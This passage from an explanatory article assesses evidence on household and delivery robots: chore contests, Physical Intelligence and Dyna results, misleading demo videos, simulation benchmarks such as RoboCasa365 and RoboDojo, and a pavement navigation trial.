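On average they succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts. The company also reports *task progress*, which is partial credit for how much of a task the robot did, and this averaged 72 per cent across all attempts. If a finished chore scores 100, the failed attempts must have scored about 42 on average, because 0.52 × 100 + 0.48 × 42 comes to 72. The robot therefore got less than halfway on average when it failed, so the failures were mostly not slips at the last step.

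Task progress can overstate how useful a robot is. The comparison model, which had not been trained on a broad range of robot data, scored 9 per cent on this measure without finishing any chore.

The results are good evidence that robots can now learn a new skill quickly. Holson picked these tasks because he thought existing methods would fail at them, and the company says most of its work was collecting data. A few years ago, each task might have been its own research project.

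These results are much weaker evidence about how the robots would do in a home. A robot that succeeds in making a sandwich half the time needs a person to notice the failures, clean up and put out fresh bread. The company's write-up leaves out the number of attempts, so it is hard to tell how precise the 52 per cent is. The average also hides differences between chores. A robot that always wiped the counter and never got the key into the lock would average 50 per cent on those two.

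Physical Intelligence's robot might fail with an unfamiliar lock, and Holson warned in Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might also make it fail at the other chores. The robot's task with the key was also easier than the one Holson had set. It picked the key up off a table, whereas he wanted somebody to drop a keyring with at least two keys into the gripper and the robot to find the right key without putting them down.

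The robots were also slow. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots took about five times as long as a person to use the key, two and a half times as long to make a sandwich, and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. The T-shirt time would exceed Holson's limit if he folds shirts at an average pace.

### A harder list

Holson responded in January 2026 with fifteen more chores, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several require speed, which the first list did not. The robot has to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, hammer a nail flush with the wood, and throw a yo-yo. Others take much longer. To win gold in the bedroom event, a robot has to put a cover on a duvet within 46 minutes, ten times as long as Holson took. A robot can also win a medal by opening a granola bar, turning to page 67 of a paperback in its hand, or helping a person carry a coffee table through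 a door.

Some readers complained that the first cleaning tasks gave a robot credit for waving a sponge around, so Holson added a large ketchup spill that the robot has to remove without leaving any residue. This is a better test because it measures whether the counter is clean.

Results published since then mostly concern the first list. In April 2026, the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed records on three of the original tasks. According to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, its robot peeled an orange by hand in 1 minute 47 seconds, while Physical Intelligence's robot took 2 minutes 46 seconds and needed a tool. Xingdong Era's robot also used a key in 49 seconds, compared with 66 for Physical Intelligence's, and learned to turn a sock inside out from 120 demonstrations, compared with 176. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place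 in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) makes the same claims.

Holson accepts a new winner if it is at least 25 per cent faster, and all three times would qualify. The orange, reportedly peeled in under two minutes, would matter most, since Physical Intelligence had called that task impossible with its gripper. But both reports appear to repeat the company's own announcement, and neither gives a success rate, so the robot may have failed most of its attempts.

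### Homes the robots had not seen

Holson's rules let a team choose the room, the table and the sock. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a Physical Intelligence test that addresses this weakness by using three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket.

Each robot had a wheeled base, an adjustable torso, two arms with pincer grippers, and four cameras. A person gave it one instruction, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and the model worked out the steps by itself. A typical task lasted two to five minutes, and the team generally ran each task ten times.

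The model had trained on about 400 hours of recordings of such robots at work in about 100 homes. These made up 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest included data from robot arms fixed to tables, laboratory recordings, and pictures and text from the web.

The robots could do the chores in all three homes. To find out why, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places, keeping the amount of data the same, and tested them in mock homes. Versions trained on more places generally did better. The one trained on 104 places did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves, so being somewhere unfamiliar made little difference to how well it did these chores. Versions trained only on the household robots' recordings, without the other sources, did much worse.

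This is some of the best evidence that robots can transfer a skill to a new place, but it does not show how often they would finish the job, because the scores measure progress through a task. For a sink task with four dishes, the team gave one point for picking up each dish and another for getting it into the sink. A robot that picked up all four but got none into the sink would score 50 per cent.

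The team also removed attempts that it had cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or other causes. That may be reasonable when comparing two models, since a broken motor is little evidence about either, but in a household a breakdown would still leave the chore unfinished.

Black and colleagues report that the robot still failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles in some homes, and that its arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe. It also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Rivière and Denain add that it often failed on the first try.

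The next model, π0.6, could fold 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home. Physical Intelligence reports a 95 per cent success rate for folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75 per cent for harder items such as jeans.

Physical Intelligence reported further progress with π0.7 in April 2026. Earlier models usually needed extra training on a difficult task to do it well. Without such training, π0.7 roughly matched those specialised models at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. This was partly because it had learned from a much wider range of recordings, including failed attempts. People scored the quality of each recording from one to five and marked the mistakes, so the model could learn what a bad attempt looks like without copying it. When the robot is working, the engineers ask the model for an attempt with a score of five and no mistakes.

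The company then tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robot had to follow sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items away or cleaning up a spill, and π0.7 succeeded much more often than its predecessors. The more varied instructions made this a harder test of transfer than the three chores from 2025, although it was easier in that a person had already divided the job into steps.

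Human help was even more important when π0.7 had to use an unfamiliar appliance. A person used verbal instructions to coach the robot through putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. Engineers can then train a planning model on those instructions so that the robot does the task alone. This may be an easy way to teach a robot, but a customer with a new air fryer would still need a coach the first time.

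Physical Intelligence also had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of arms much longer and heavier than most in its training data. Although that robot had never trained on laundry, the model did about as well as expert operators controlling the arms for this task for the first time. It also matched specialised models on tasks that require remembering earlier events, so Paxton's complaint that models like π0.7 lack even a short memory is becoming out of date.

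### How many attempts are enough

Companies ran all of these trials on their own robots, and Black and colleagues made only about ten attempts per task. If a robot finishes a chore 7 times out of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). Ten attempts are enough to distinguish a robot that usually works from one that never does, but too few to distinguish a good robot from a mediocre one.

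Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test at the Toyota Research Institute, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. They tested whether a robot does better at a task if it first learns from many tasks and then trains on that one, or if it only ever learns that one. According to Rivière and Denain, the test included 1,800 runs on physical robots and 47,000 in simulation. The models with broad training did at least as well as those trained on only one task on nearly all tasks.

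The number of runs matters because the differences between robot models are often modest. If one robot succeeds 70 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, a laboratory needs about 290 attempts with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At five minutes an attempt, including the time to put everything back, that is about 48 hours of work for a single chore. This helps explain why most companies don't do so many runs, and why Toyota's researchers ran most of their tests in simulation. Simulated runs take less work but are a weaker guide to how robots will handle real objects.

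The Toyota study compares one approach with another rather than robots with people. A broadly trained model could match a specialist whether both succeed 95 per cent of the time or only 50. The study still supports the value of broad training better than Physical Intelligence's December comparison, in which the rival model failed at everything, making it hard to tell how large the benefit would be over a good specialist.

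### Folding the same thing all day

Robots come much closer to everyday reliability when the job stays the same. The start-up Dyna Robotics ran its DYNA-1 model for 24 hours without a break or human intervention, and Rivière and Denain report that it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4 per cent success rate. That means it failed about five times. If the failures were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.4 per cent.

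Dyna's robot reportedly worked at about 60 per cent of human speed. It folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds, which implies that a person would need a full minute to fold one. That seems slow, so perhaps the fold was elaborate, or the comparison counted only the time the robot spent folding.

Dyna has since put its robots to work at a commercial laundry, where they folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months. The laundry accepted 99 per cent of them. This is stronger evidence than the napkin test because the robots worked for much longer and served paying customers. About 2,000 towels were still not good enough, though someone could refold them. The acceptance rate covers only finished towels, so it does not measure how often staff had to help the robots.

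Towels are unusually easy for a robot to handle because they are flat, rectangular and much the same every time, and a laundry can deliver them to the machine in the same way all day. Dyna has also shown a later model folding shirts of different sizes and fabrics at about 40 an hour, and demonstrated folding in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall. Its robots can therefore cope with some new places and garments, though apparently not with new types of garment. The figures all come from Dyna.

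Dyna reports a success rate of about 99 per cent on uniform items such as towels in commercial use, while Physical Intelligence reports 75 per cent on harder clothes such as jeans. Household laundry includes both, so the gap between them is a more useful guide than any single success rate.

### The 2026 Games

Outside contests should be a useful check on what companies report about themselves. The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, included more practical work. According to a Reuters report carried by SBS, there were more than 50 events over five days, some modelled on factories and restaurants. Judges considered whether a robot could solve a buyer's problem. *Faster, higher, stronger* (Gunz, 2026), an investor's commentary, reports that more than 2,000 robots took part and that the organisers restricted remote control and banned it in some events.

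Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that the robots broke records in the sprints but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. Hammering a nail is only a silver-medal task on Holson's second list. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers the non-sporting events the true test. A cable may lie at the wrong angle or a package may shift, and the robot has to notice and recover without a person stepping in.

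A contest like this ranks the robots that enter, so the winner of an event could still fail most of the time. The organisers plan to add more housework events in 2027, including cooking complex dishes and ironing, according to Il Foglio's *Record-breaking humanoids* (2026). The results will be much more useful if the organisers publish the number of attempts and failures as well as the medals.

### How films of robots mislead

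Most people's impression of household robots comes from short videos made by the companies that sell them. Even a genuine video can mislead viewers about what the robot can do.

The simplest way to overstate a robot's reliability is to show only its best attempt. In January 2026, Figure announced that its humanoid had completed a four-minute task made up of 61 actions, according to the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Suppose a robot gets each action right 95 per cent of the time and any failure ends the attempt. It would complete all 61 about once in 23 tries. A team could make that many attempts in an hour and a half, plus setup time, and end up with a flawless film. Figure's robot may well be much more reliable than this, but one successful run cannot show that.

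Films also tend to leave out the people who reset the scene before each attempt by crumpling the shirt again, dirtying the pan or returning the cup to its place. A careful assistant will tend to put things where the robot can handle them, but at home the robot would have to start from whatever mess it or the family had left. Google DeepMind's work on tying shoelaces suggests how much the starting position matters. Rivière and Denain report that its robot succeeded 70 per cent of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40 per cent on a messy version after 3,000.

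Sped-up video hides how slow robots are. Rivière and Denain found films of bedroom tidying that ran at up to ten times normal speed. In a film of a robot putting wireless earphones into their case, the speed varied so much that Rivière and Denain could only guess how long the task had taken. Holson's second list still requires an uncut video but no longer requires normal speed, because he had decided that he could not get robot companies to post normal-speed videos.

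Viewers should also check how much of the work a person is doing. In a furniture assembly demonstration from the University of California, Berkeley, the robot held the planks, one of which had special handles, while a person drove in all the screws. In some videos of home robots, a remote worker controls the robot. 1X's video of its Neo robot watering plants did not appear autonomous to Rivière and Denain.

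An uncut film of a long shift avoids most of these problems. Figure released one of a humanoid sorting packages for an hour. The robot sorted over 95 per cent of them correctly, but it struggled occasionally and took roughly four times as long as a human worker. The film is more informative than a perfect clip because viewers can count the failures themselves.

### Fourteen tasks, five grades

In their February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain tried to find out what such films don't show. For each of 14 tasks, they looked for the best robot of any shape and considered how reliable, fast and expensive it was, and whether it could handle new objects and places.

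They then gave the task one of five grades. "Early research" means robots have done only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means individual skills work, but only under severe constraints. A task is "validated in lab" once robots can do most of it with reasonable reliability in a controlled setting. "Pilot deployment" means real use in a limited area, and "production deployment" means commercial use with proven economic value.

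| Task | Grade in February 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Robots had single skills, such as grilling meat, but had made no pasta or salad |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A person still did the screwing |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Robots had plugged in cables only where the ports were easy to reach |
| Insert small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | No evidence of transfer to new locks or objects |
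| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Robots spilled water on leaves and floors |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot could do the dishes, storage and surfaces |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | No robot had removed the bag from an indoor bin or closed it |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | Over 95% accuracy, but much slower than a worker |
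| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use only for towels and napkins |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Transfer to new homes, but frequent failures on the first try |
| Carry a person through a building | Pilot deployment | Real use in airports and hospitals, but no single robot did everything |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Paying customers, but only in small zones |
| Pick and place varied items | Production deployment | Over 99% reliability in warehouses |
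| Navigate under water | Production deployment | Several years of commercial use |

None of the six household tasks had progressed beyond the laboratory grades, but the grades depend partly on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. Their definition of cooking is demanding, because it requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, and robots cannot yet make a salad. Their definition of food delivery is more lenient, because the task ends at the customer's "location", so a robot can pass without opening a door or climbing the stairs.

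Later work has filled some of the gaps. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can replace the bag in a bin, including a step that no robot had managed as of February. The trial seems to have covered changing the bag but not carrying the rubbish outdoors, so the task's overall grade probably still stands. The same model can slice a courgette and peel vegetables, which people had done beforehand in the cooking demonstrations that Rivière and Denain reviewed. These jobs are only part of making a meal, and cooking remains at the early research stage.

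Rivière and Denain described food delivery robots working in small zones in a handful of cities, but by autumn 2026 thousands were working in dozens of places. Judged by scale alone, food delivery now looks closer to production than to a pilot. Production also requires proven economic value and adequate safety, and a larger fleet does not prove either.

Their most important finding is that companies rarely demonstrate transfer, and they advise readers not to assume it unless a test has shown it. Laundry and bedroom tidying were the exceptions among the household tasks, but those tests mostly varied the home and the objects, not the objects' condition. Loading a nearly full dishwasher is a different problem from loading an empty one, and dried egg is harder to remove than fresh egg.

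The trials of π0.7 weaken this finding somewhat, because they covered new kitchens, new instructions and a new pair of arms. But transfer is becoming harder to measure. Physical Intelligence concedes that it struggles to say how new its test instructions are, because its training data is now so broad. A robot that does well in an unfamiliar kitchen may have worked out something new, or may have practised something very similar in one of the many homes where it trained.

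## Benchmarks that give every robot model the same tasks

Physical Intelligence and Dyna both report success rates for folding laundry, but these do not show which company has the better robot, because each chose its own garments, room and definition of success. In a *benchmark*, the organisers fix the tasks, starting conditions, time limit and scoring, and every laboratory runs its model under those conditions.

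Most robot benchmarks use simulation, because a computer can run many kitchens at once and put everything back in an instant.

### How a simulated kitchen works

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 365 kitchen tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens. The researchers copied the floor plans of 50 American homes from the property website Zillow and combined each with 50 sets of cabinets, appliances and surfaces. The robot is a simulated arm on a wheeled base.

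Sixty-five of the tasks require a single skill, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. The other 300 combine several skills. The team created these by having a language model list common kitchen activities, such as boiling water and storing leftovers, and outline tasks for each one. The tasks therefore may not match the chores that households most want a robot to do.

People steered the simulated robot through 300 of the tasks, 100 times each, and laboratories train their models on recordings of these runs. In each test attempt, the model controls the robot until it finishes the task or reaches a limit on the number of simulator steps. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (Ma, Ma and Ma, 2026) lists limits from 450 steps for turning on a microwave to 4,350 for searing meat. Software can decide whether an attempt succeeded because the simulator stores the exact position of every object.

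RoboCasa365's main test uses 50 of the tasks: 18 single-skill tasks, 16 multi-step tasks that also appear in the training recordings, and 16 multi-step tasks that do not. "Seen" and "unseen" refer here to tasks, though in other benchmarks they can refer to objects or rooms. The kitchens come from the training set, so unfamiliar rooms cannot explain a low score.

### Where the 88 per cent figure comes from

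Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI by a Stanford University institute, reports that robots succeeded in 12 per cent of household tasks in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated homes. The report's opening highlights wrongly describe these as "real household tasks". In 2026, news stories based on the report spread the claim that robots fail at 88 per cent of household tasks.

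The contest is based on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 household activities that researchers drew from surveys of what people wanted robots to help with. The tasks are long, and the robot has to move around the home as well as handle things. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, had a full success rate of 12.4 per cent on test cases that the organisers held back. The lowest-scoring of the five teams in Stanford HAI's chart had a rate of 5.2 per cent.

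More accurately, the best entry in a 2025 contest failed in 88 per cent of its attempts at long household tasks in simulation. This figure is an average over attempts, so it does not mean that robots can do 12 per cent of chores and none of the rest.

The contest also gave partial credit for the share of a task's subgoals that the robot achieved. The winner scored about 26 per cent. Complete successes account for 12.4 points of that, so its failed attempts must have averaged about 16 per cent. The typical failure in the BEHAVIOR Challenge therefore came early in the task, and fixing a few slips at the end would not have helped much. By comparison, Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 42 per cent on their failed attempts at Holson's chores, which were mostly shorter.

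Stanford HAI contrasts the 12 per cent with a success rate of 89.4 per cent on RLBench, another benchmark, and attributes the gap to homes being less predictable than laboratories. But both results come from simulation, so the difference in the tasks is a better explanation. RLBench's 18 tasks are short, such as stacking objects, and the model gets 100 demonstrations of each. The best score on them rose from about 48 per cent in 2022 to nearly 90 per cent in 2025, so results from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge may also go out of date quickly.

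### One skill at a time, or several in a row

RoboCasa365 lets researchers compare short and long tasks within a single benchmark. Nasiriany and colleagues trained four models on the same recordings. The best was GR00T N1.5, made by the chip company NVIDIA, which succeeded in 43 per cent of attempts at single skills, 9.6 per cent at familiar multi-step tasks and 4.4 per cent at unfamiliar ones. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the model that had tidied three real homes, scored 39.6, 7.1 and 1.2 per cent. One member of the team also works at NVIDIA, but Nasiriany and colleagues do not claim that GR00T is better in general.

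Much of the drop occurs because multi-step tasks require several skills to succeed in a row. If a robot succeeds at each skill 43 per cent of the time and failures are independent, it completes two in a row 18 per cent of the time and three in a row 8 per cent. GR00T's 9.6 per cent on familiar multi-step tasks is about what this calculation predicts for the shorter ones. The further fall to 4.4 per cent on unfamiliar tasks is more likely because GR00T failed to apply what it had learned to new tasks, since these were about as difficult as the familiar ones.

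A later test shows how much a score can depend on who runs the benchmark. Ma and colleagues, at a company in Beijing, added a component to GR00T N1.5 that predicts the results of four possible movements and picks the most promising. In their own test, the system succeeded in 207 of 2,500 attempts, or 8.3 per cent. In a subsequent test by the benchmark's maintainers, posted on 28 September 2026, it succeeded in 354 of 1,500 attempts, or 23.6 per cent.

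| Tasks | GR00T N1.5, original test | GR00T N1.5, 1.5 times the time limit | Ma and colleagues' system, own test | Same system, maintainers' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 43.0% | 50.7% | 16.7% | 48.3% |
| Multi-step, in training | 9.6% | 14.8% | 4.8% | 16.3% |
| Multi-step, not in training | 4.4% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| All 50 tasks | 20.0% | 23.9% | 8.3% | 23.6% |

The gap between 8.3 and 23.6 per cent is too large to be due to chance, which would shift either figure by only a point or two over so many attempts. Ma and colleagues do not explain the gap, and they note that the maintainers did not publish all their settings. The most likely cause is the company's set-up. GR00T N1.5 also scored only 7 to 8 per cent when the company tested it without the new component, although one of those tests used different kitchens. On the official leaderboard, GR00T N1.5 scores 23.9 per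 cent, so there is no sign that the extra component helps.

The maintainers' results vary widely by task. The robot moved an object from the sink to the counter in 29 of 30 attempts and opened the head of a stand mixer in 24, but it turned off the stove in only 4. It scrubbed a chopping board in 14 attempts, loaded a dishwasher in 7 and never prepared coffee. Of the 16 multi-step tasks that were not in the training data, it failed every attempt at nine, including gathering tableware and sorting condiments. With only 30 attempts per task, the true success rate on a task where the robot scored zero could still be nearly 10 per cent.

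The robot reached a specified place in the kitchen in only 8 of 30 attempts, even though navigation is usually easier for robots than handling objects. This system had to learn driving and arm movements together from the same recordings. Delivery robots have separate navigation software and a stored map, so this result is weak evidence of how well they navigate.

### When the conditions change

The robot maker X Square Robot designed a benchmark to measure how models perform when test conditions differ from training. It has 44 tasks, and the training recordings come from a simulated booth with green screens. For the test, the software can change the lighting, the table, the objects and their positions, or the wording of the instruction. On some tasks it also changes the robot itself, for instance by swapping the gripper or moving a camera.

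In X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), the strongest of four models succeeded in 53.9 per cent of attempts under familiar conditions but only 34.3 per cent under new ones. By contrast, unfamiliar homes made little difference to π0.5 in the test by Black and colleagues. π0.5 had trained in about 100 homes, whereas the X2Real recordings all come from the same kind of booth. Both results fit the idea that robots cope with new places if their training included enough different ones.

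Changing the conditions also makes cheating harder. A simulated scene can repeat exactly, so a laboratory can tune its model to the test scenes. X Square Robot points out that the model could even memorise where every object will be. X2Real counters this by generating new combinations of objects, layouts and instructions.

Shared tests on physical robots would be more conclusive, but they are expensive, slow and hard to repeat exactly. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 on physical robots under a standard procedure. Its simulated robot has two arms fixed 60 centimetres apart. The tasks test five abilities: coping with changed objects and layouts, precision, long sequences, memory, and following open-ended instructions.

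### General AI models as robot controllers

Some entries on RoboDojo's leaderboard use general AI models, the kind that power chatbots and write software, rather than robot models. Such a model can control a robot by looking at the camera images and choosing each movement of the gripper. It can also write a short program that finds an object, moves the arm and checks the result.

Writing programs to control the robot works much better than choosing its movements directly. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, averaged 22 per cent on RoboDojo's simulated tasks when it chose the movements directly. PyRUA-Lean, a system in which an AI model writes code during the task, averaged 50 per cent. The table shows five such entries as they stood on 24 October 2026.

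| Entry | Changed conditions | Precision | Long sequences | Memory | Open-ended instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRUA-Lean | 43% | 38% | 44% | 68% | 58% | 50% |
| HexaShell-Preview | 35% | 32% | 32% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| EmbodiedEvo | 31% | 16% | 22% | 77% | 49% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct control | 31% | 4% | 8% | 39% | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 6% | 2% |

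Even good systems fail nearly every time on some tasks, which the averages don't show. According to *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), GPT-6 Astra folded clothes in 72 per cent of attempts under direct control, but it never hung up the mugs or packed the objects into a box. PyRUA-Lean packed the box in 32 per cent of attempts, more than any other entry, but hung up the mugs in only 2 per cent. It poured liquid into a cup in 8 per cent of attempts, compared with 67 per cent for the best entry on that task.

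Results from a few months earlier were much worse, although they come from a different benchmark. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, tested how well general models could steer a simulated arm through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. The models succeeded in between 0 and 5.5 per cent of attempts. Newer models were better at reaching and grasping the object, but they rarely finished the task.

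The models struggled partly because they had trouble judging positions from pictures. When the team added a pointer that reported which object it was on and how far away the object was, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raised its success rate on ten of the tasks from 6 to 32 per cent. Giving models more time to reason made little difference in most of the tests.

Berman and colleagues also had the general models supervise a vision-language-action model by accepting, adjusting or replacing each of its movements. This worked far better than direct control, but on familiar tasks every pair did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, because the supervisors interfered with good decisions. On three new tasks that the vision-language-action model could not do at all, the strongest supervisors sometimes succeeded.

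The team also tested navigation with a real four-legged robot, using general models to give directions and separate software to move its legs. None of the models could guide it through a full lap of an office corridor. They missed turnings, or took a turning and then tried to take it again. In one run, the robot walked into a small bin that the model had classed as out of the way, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Another model detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot towards the door until someone stopped it.

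The models' main problem was keeping track of where the robot was. A simple compass reading improved every model's results in the simulated navigation tests. The office failures support Avride's decision not to let its vision-language model steer. They are not evidence that delivery robots get lost, because those robots do not depend on a general model to track their location.

### Programs that improve by practice

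The results are better when an AI model can practise on the robot beforehand. In *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents developed programs for a pair of physical arms. One planned the experiments, and the other wrote and ran the code, studied the images and logs, and corrected the mistakes. The finished program could run without a general AI model, which made it faster. Stacking five blocks and putting them back took about three minutes, whereas PyRUA-Lean needed nearly 14 because it spent most of the time working out what to do next.

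The agents produced such programs for seven of eight tasks, including folding a towel and playing noughts and crosses. The first success took between 1.5 and 45 hours. The program for the remaining task, plugging in a network cable, failed in all four attempts on its own but succeeded in 10 of 17 when GPT-6 Astra made decisions between the steps.

The paper reports an average success rate of 91.1 per cent across the eight tasks. This is impressive for physical robots, but the figure includes attempts made during development with many versions of each program, so it does not measure how well the finished programs work. People also helped occasionally. In one case a person told the agent about a better way to recognise objects, and in another someone worked out that the robot was repeatedly avoiding a collision that did not exist.

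A stricter test used simulated RoboDojo tasks with layouts that the agents had not seen. After the agents learned the range of positions to expect and developed their programs further, the success rate for stacking bowls rose from 0 to 86 per cent. The rate rose only from 0 to 18 per cent for inserting a key and from 2 to 7 per cent for packing objects into a box, and it stayed at zero for storing a laptop and headphones. Because the agents got the extra information and the extra development together, it is unclear which helped.

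The programs had some value beyond the tasks they were written for. Agents that could reuse skills from earlier tasks averaged 40 per cent on eight new simulated tasks, compared with 21 per cent for agents that started from scratch. Results did not improve on three of the eight tasks.

Wang and colleagues also report an average of 84.4 per cent on RoboDojo, which does not fit their other figures. They give scores of 41, 74 and 56 per cent for three of the five equally weighted task groups. Even with perfect scores in the other two, the average would be about 74 per cent.

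### What a low score means for a home or a street

A strict time limit can make a robot look less capable than it is. Someone who is out at work may not mind if the washing-up takes three hours, but a robot that runs out of time fails the benchmark task. In *RoboCasa365*, GR00T's overall score rose from 20 to 23.9 per cent when the time limit was extended by half. Its score on unfamiliar multi-step tasks did not improve, so the time limit was probably not the main obstacle there. Limits on the number of decisions can matter too. The RoboDojo test in *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) allows AI agents 100 commands and between 400 and 700 simulator steps, depending on the task.

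A simulator's imperfect physics may also make a robot fail at a task it could do in a real kitchen, or let a model succeed with tricks that work only in simulation. X Square Robot tried to reduce both problems by adjusting its simulated arms until they followed the real ones to within millimetres. It then compared the same model's scores in simulation and on a physical robot, and found a correlation of 0.84.

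This correlation is fairly strong. Its square is about 0.71, so a straight line through the simulated scores would account for about 71 per cent of the variation in the real ones. But a correlation does not show that the scores are equally high. If a robot succeeded exactly half as often in reality as in simulation, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. X2Real may therefore be good at showing which tasks are harder for a robot, without showing how often the robot would succeed in a home. X Square Robot notes that BEHAVIOR-1K and RoboCasa365 do not tie their scores to physical performance, so their percentages are even less reliable as forecasts.

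The weaknesses are more believable than the exact percentages because several also appear in physical robots. Precise work was hard outside simulation too, both in Holson's chores and with the network cable, and Physical Intelligence's robots struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles in real homes. A bad simulator or a short time limit can't explain those failures.

For delivery, these benchmarks are most relevant to the steps that companies currently leave to people. A robot that inserts a key in 18 per cent of simulated attempts could not reliably let itself into a block of flats. The benchmarks are much less relevant to travel along the pavement, for which researchers have separate simulators.

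Most of these benchmarks also don't test whether a robot asks for help, which delivery robots do often. ResponsibleRobotBench is an exception. Stanford HAI describes it as a set of 23 tasks involving electrical, fire, chemical and human hazards. A robot succeeds only if it finishes the task safely, and it has to request human assistance when necessary. The best model in the published results, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, succeeded 64 per cent of the time.

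## Tests of the single steps of a delivery

Driving along the pavement has the strongest test evidence of any delivery step, because researchers have measured it on real streets. Many of the robots in these tests rely on a single camera, which makes the task harder for them than for commercial robots with lidar and a stored map. Much of the evidence for the last few metres, from the kerb to the customer, comes from companies' own demonstrations.

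### Following a pavement with one camera

*From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowPilot, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, that steers a delivery robot using one ordinary camera and satellite positioning. FlowPilot takes in the last 11 camera frames, about half a second of video, plus a rough position and a point to head for. It produces a path for the next four seconds, which a simple controller turns into movement.

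There is often more than one good path. If a bin stands in the middle of the pavement, the robot can pass it on the left or on the right, but a model that predicts the average of the paths people took would drive into the bin. He and colleagues therefore grouped the paths in their training data into 64 typical ones. FlowPilot scores how well each one suits the scene and adjusts its shape to fit.

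The adjustment uses a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a typical path with random noise, and the model learns how to move each point towards the path a person drove. If x₀ is the noise and x₁ is the person's path, the model learns to predict the difference, x₁ − x₀. On the street, the model starts from noisy versions of the typical paths and corrects them in four steps.

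A model like this can learn to head straight for the destination, ignoring obstacles and the edge of the pavement. To prevent this, He and colleagues hid the destination in 90 per cent of the training examples and limited how much weight the model could give it. Without that limit, the success rate on simulated 20-metre stretches of pavement fell from 42 to 29 per cent.

The training data came mainly from people driving robots remotely. The team first trained FlowPilot on recordings from other robots and vehicles, then on about 300 hours of video from a fleet of 281 robots in several cities. Next, the team let FlowPilot drive while an operator watched. Whenever the operator took over, the system stored both the path FlowPilot had planned and the one the operator drove. Further training made the operator's path more likely relative to FlowPilot's, with a penalty for moving far from the original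 model. Companies use a similar method to train chatbots on human preferences.

### What happened on the street

In the main field trial, He and colleagues tested the robot on 16 routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres. A safety operator took over with a joystick whenever the robot got too close to something or drifted off the walkway. After the preference training, the operator drove 1.2 per cent of the distance, or about 34 metres, down from 2 per cent before. The best of three older systems needed a person for about 8 per cent of the distance.

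The number of interventions is less clear, because the paper reports it per unit of distance without naming the unit. *AURA* (2026), which reports a street trial of the same size, counts interventions per 100 metres. If He and colleagues did the same, their robot needed about two interventions before the preference training and one after it, so the reported 52 per cent improvement would reflect a difference of about one intervention. If the unit was 10 metres, the robot needed about twenty before and ten after. Their paper gives no collision rate for the trial because the operator stepped in to keep the robot safe.

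The trial shows that a robot with one camera can follow a pavement for most of the way. But it covered only 2.8 kilometres, less than two typical deliveries, which is far too short to show how often the robot would hit something. The team also ran ten trials at dusk and at night, covering about 17.8 kilometres, and again found that preference training reduced the need for help.

FlowPilot got stuck in a narrow space with pedestrians and other robots, where it kept stopping until someone intervened. It also got stuck at a crossing when a pedestrian stood still, where it waited and did not try edging forward or moving to one side. Its software ran on an external computer, which received the video over a network and sent back directions 10 to 20 times a second. This is reasonable for an experiment, but a commercial robot that worked this way would have to stop whenever it lost its connection.

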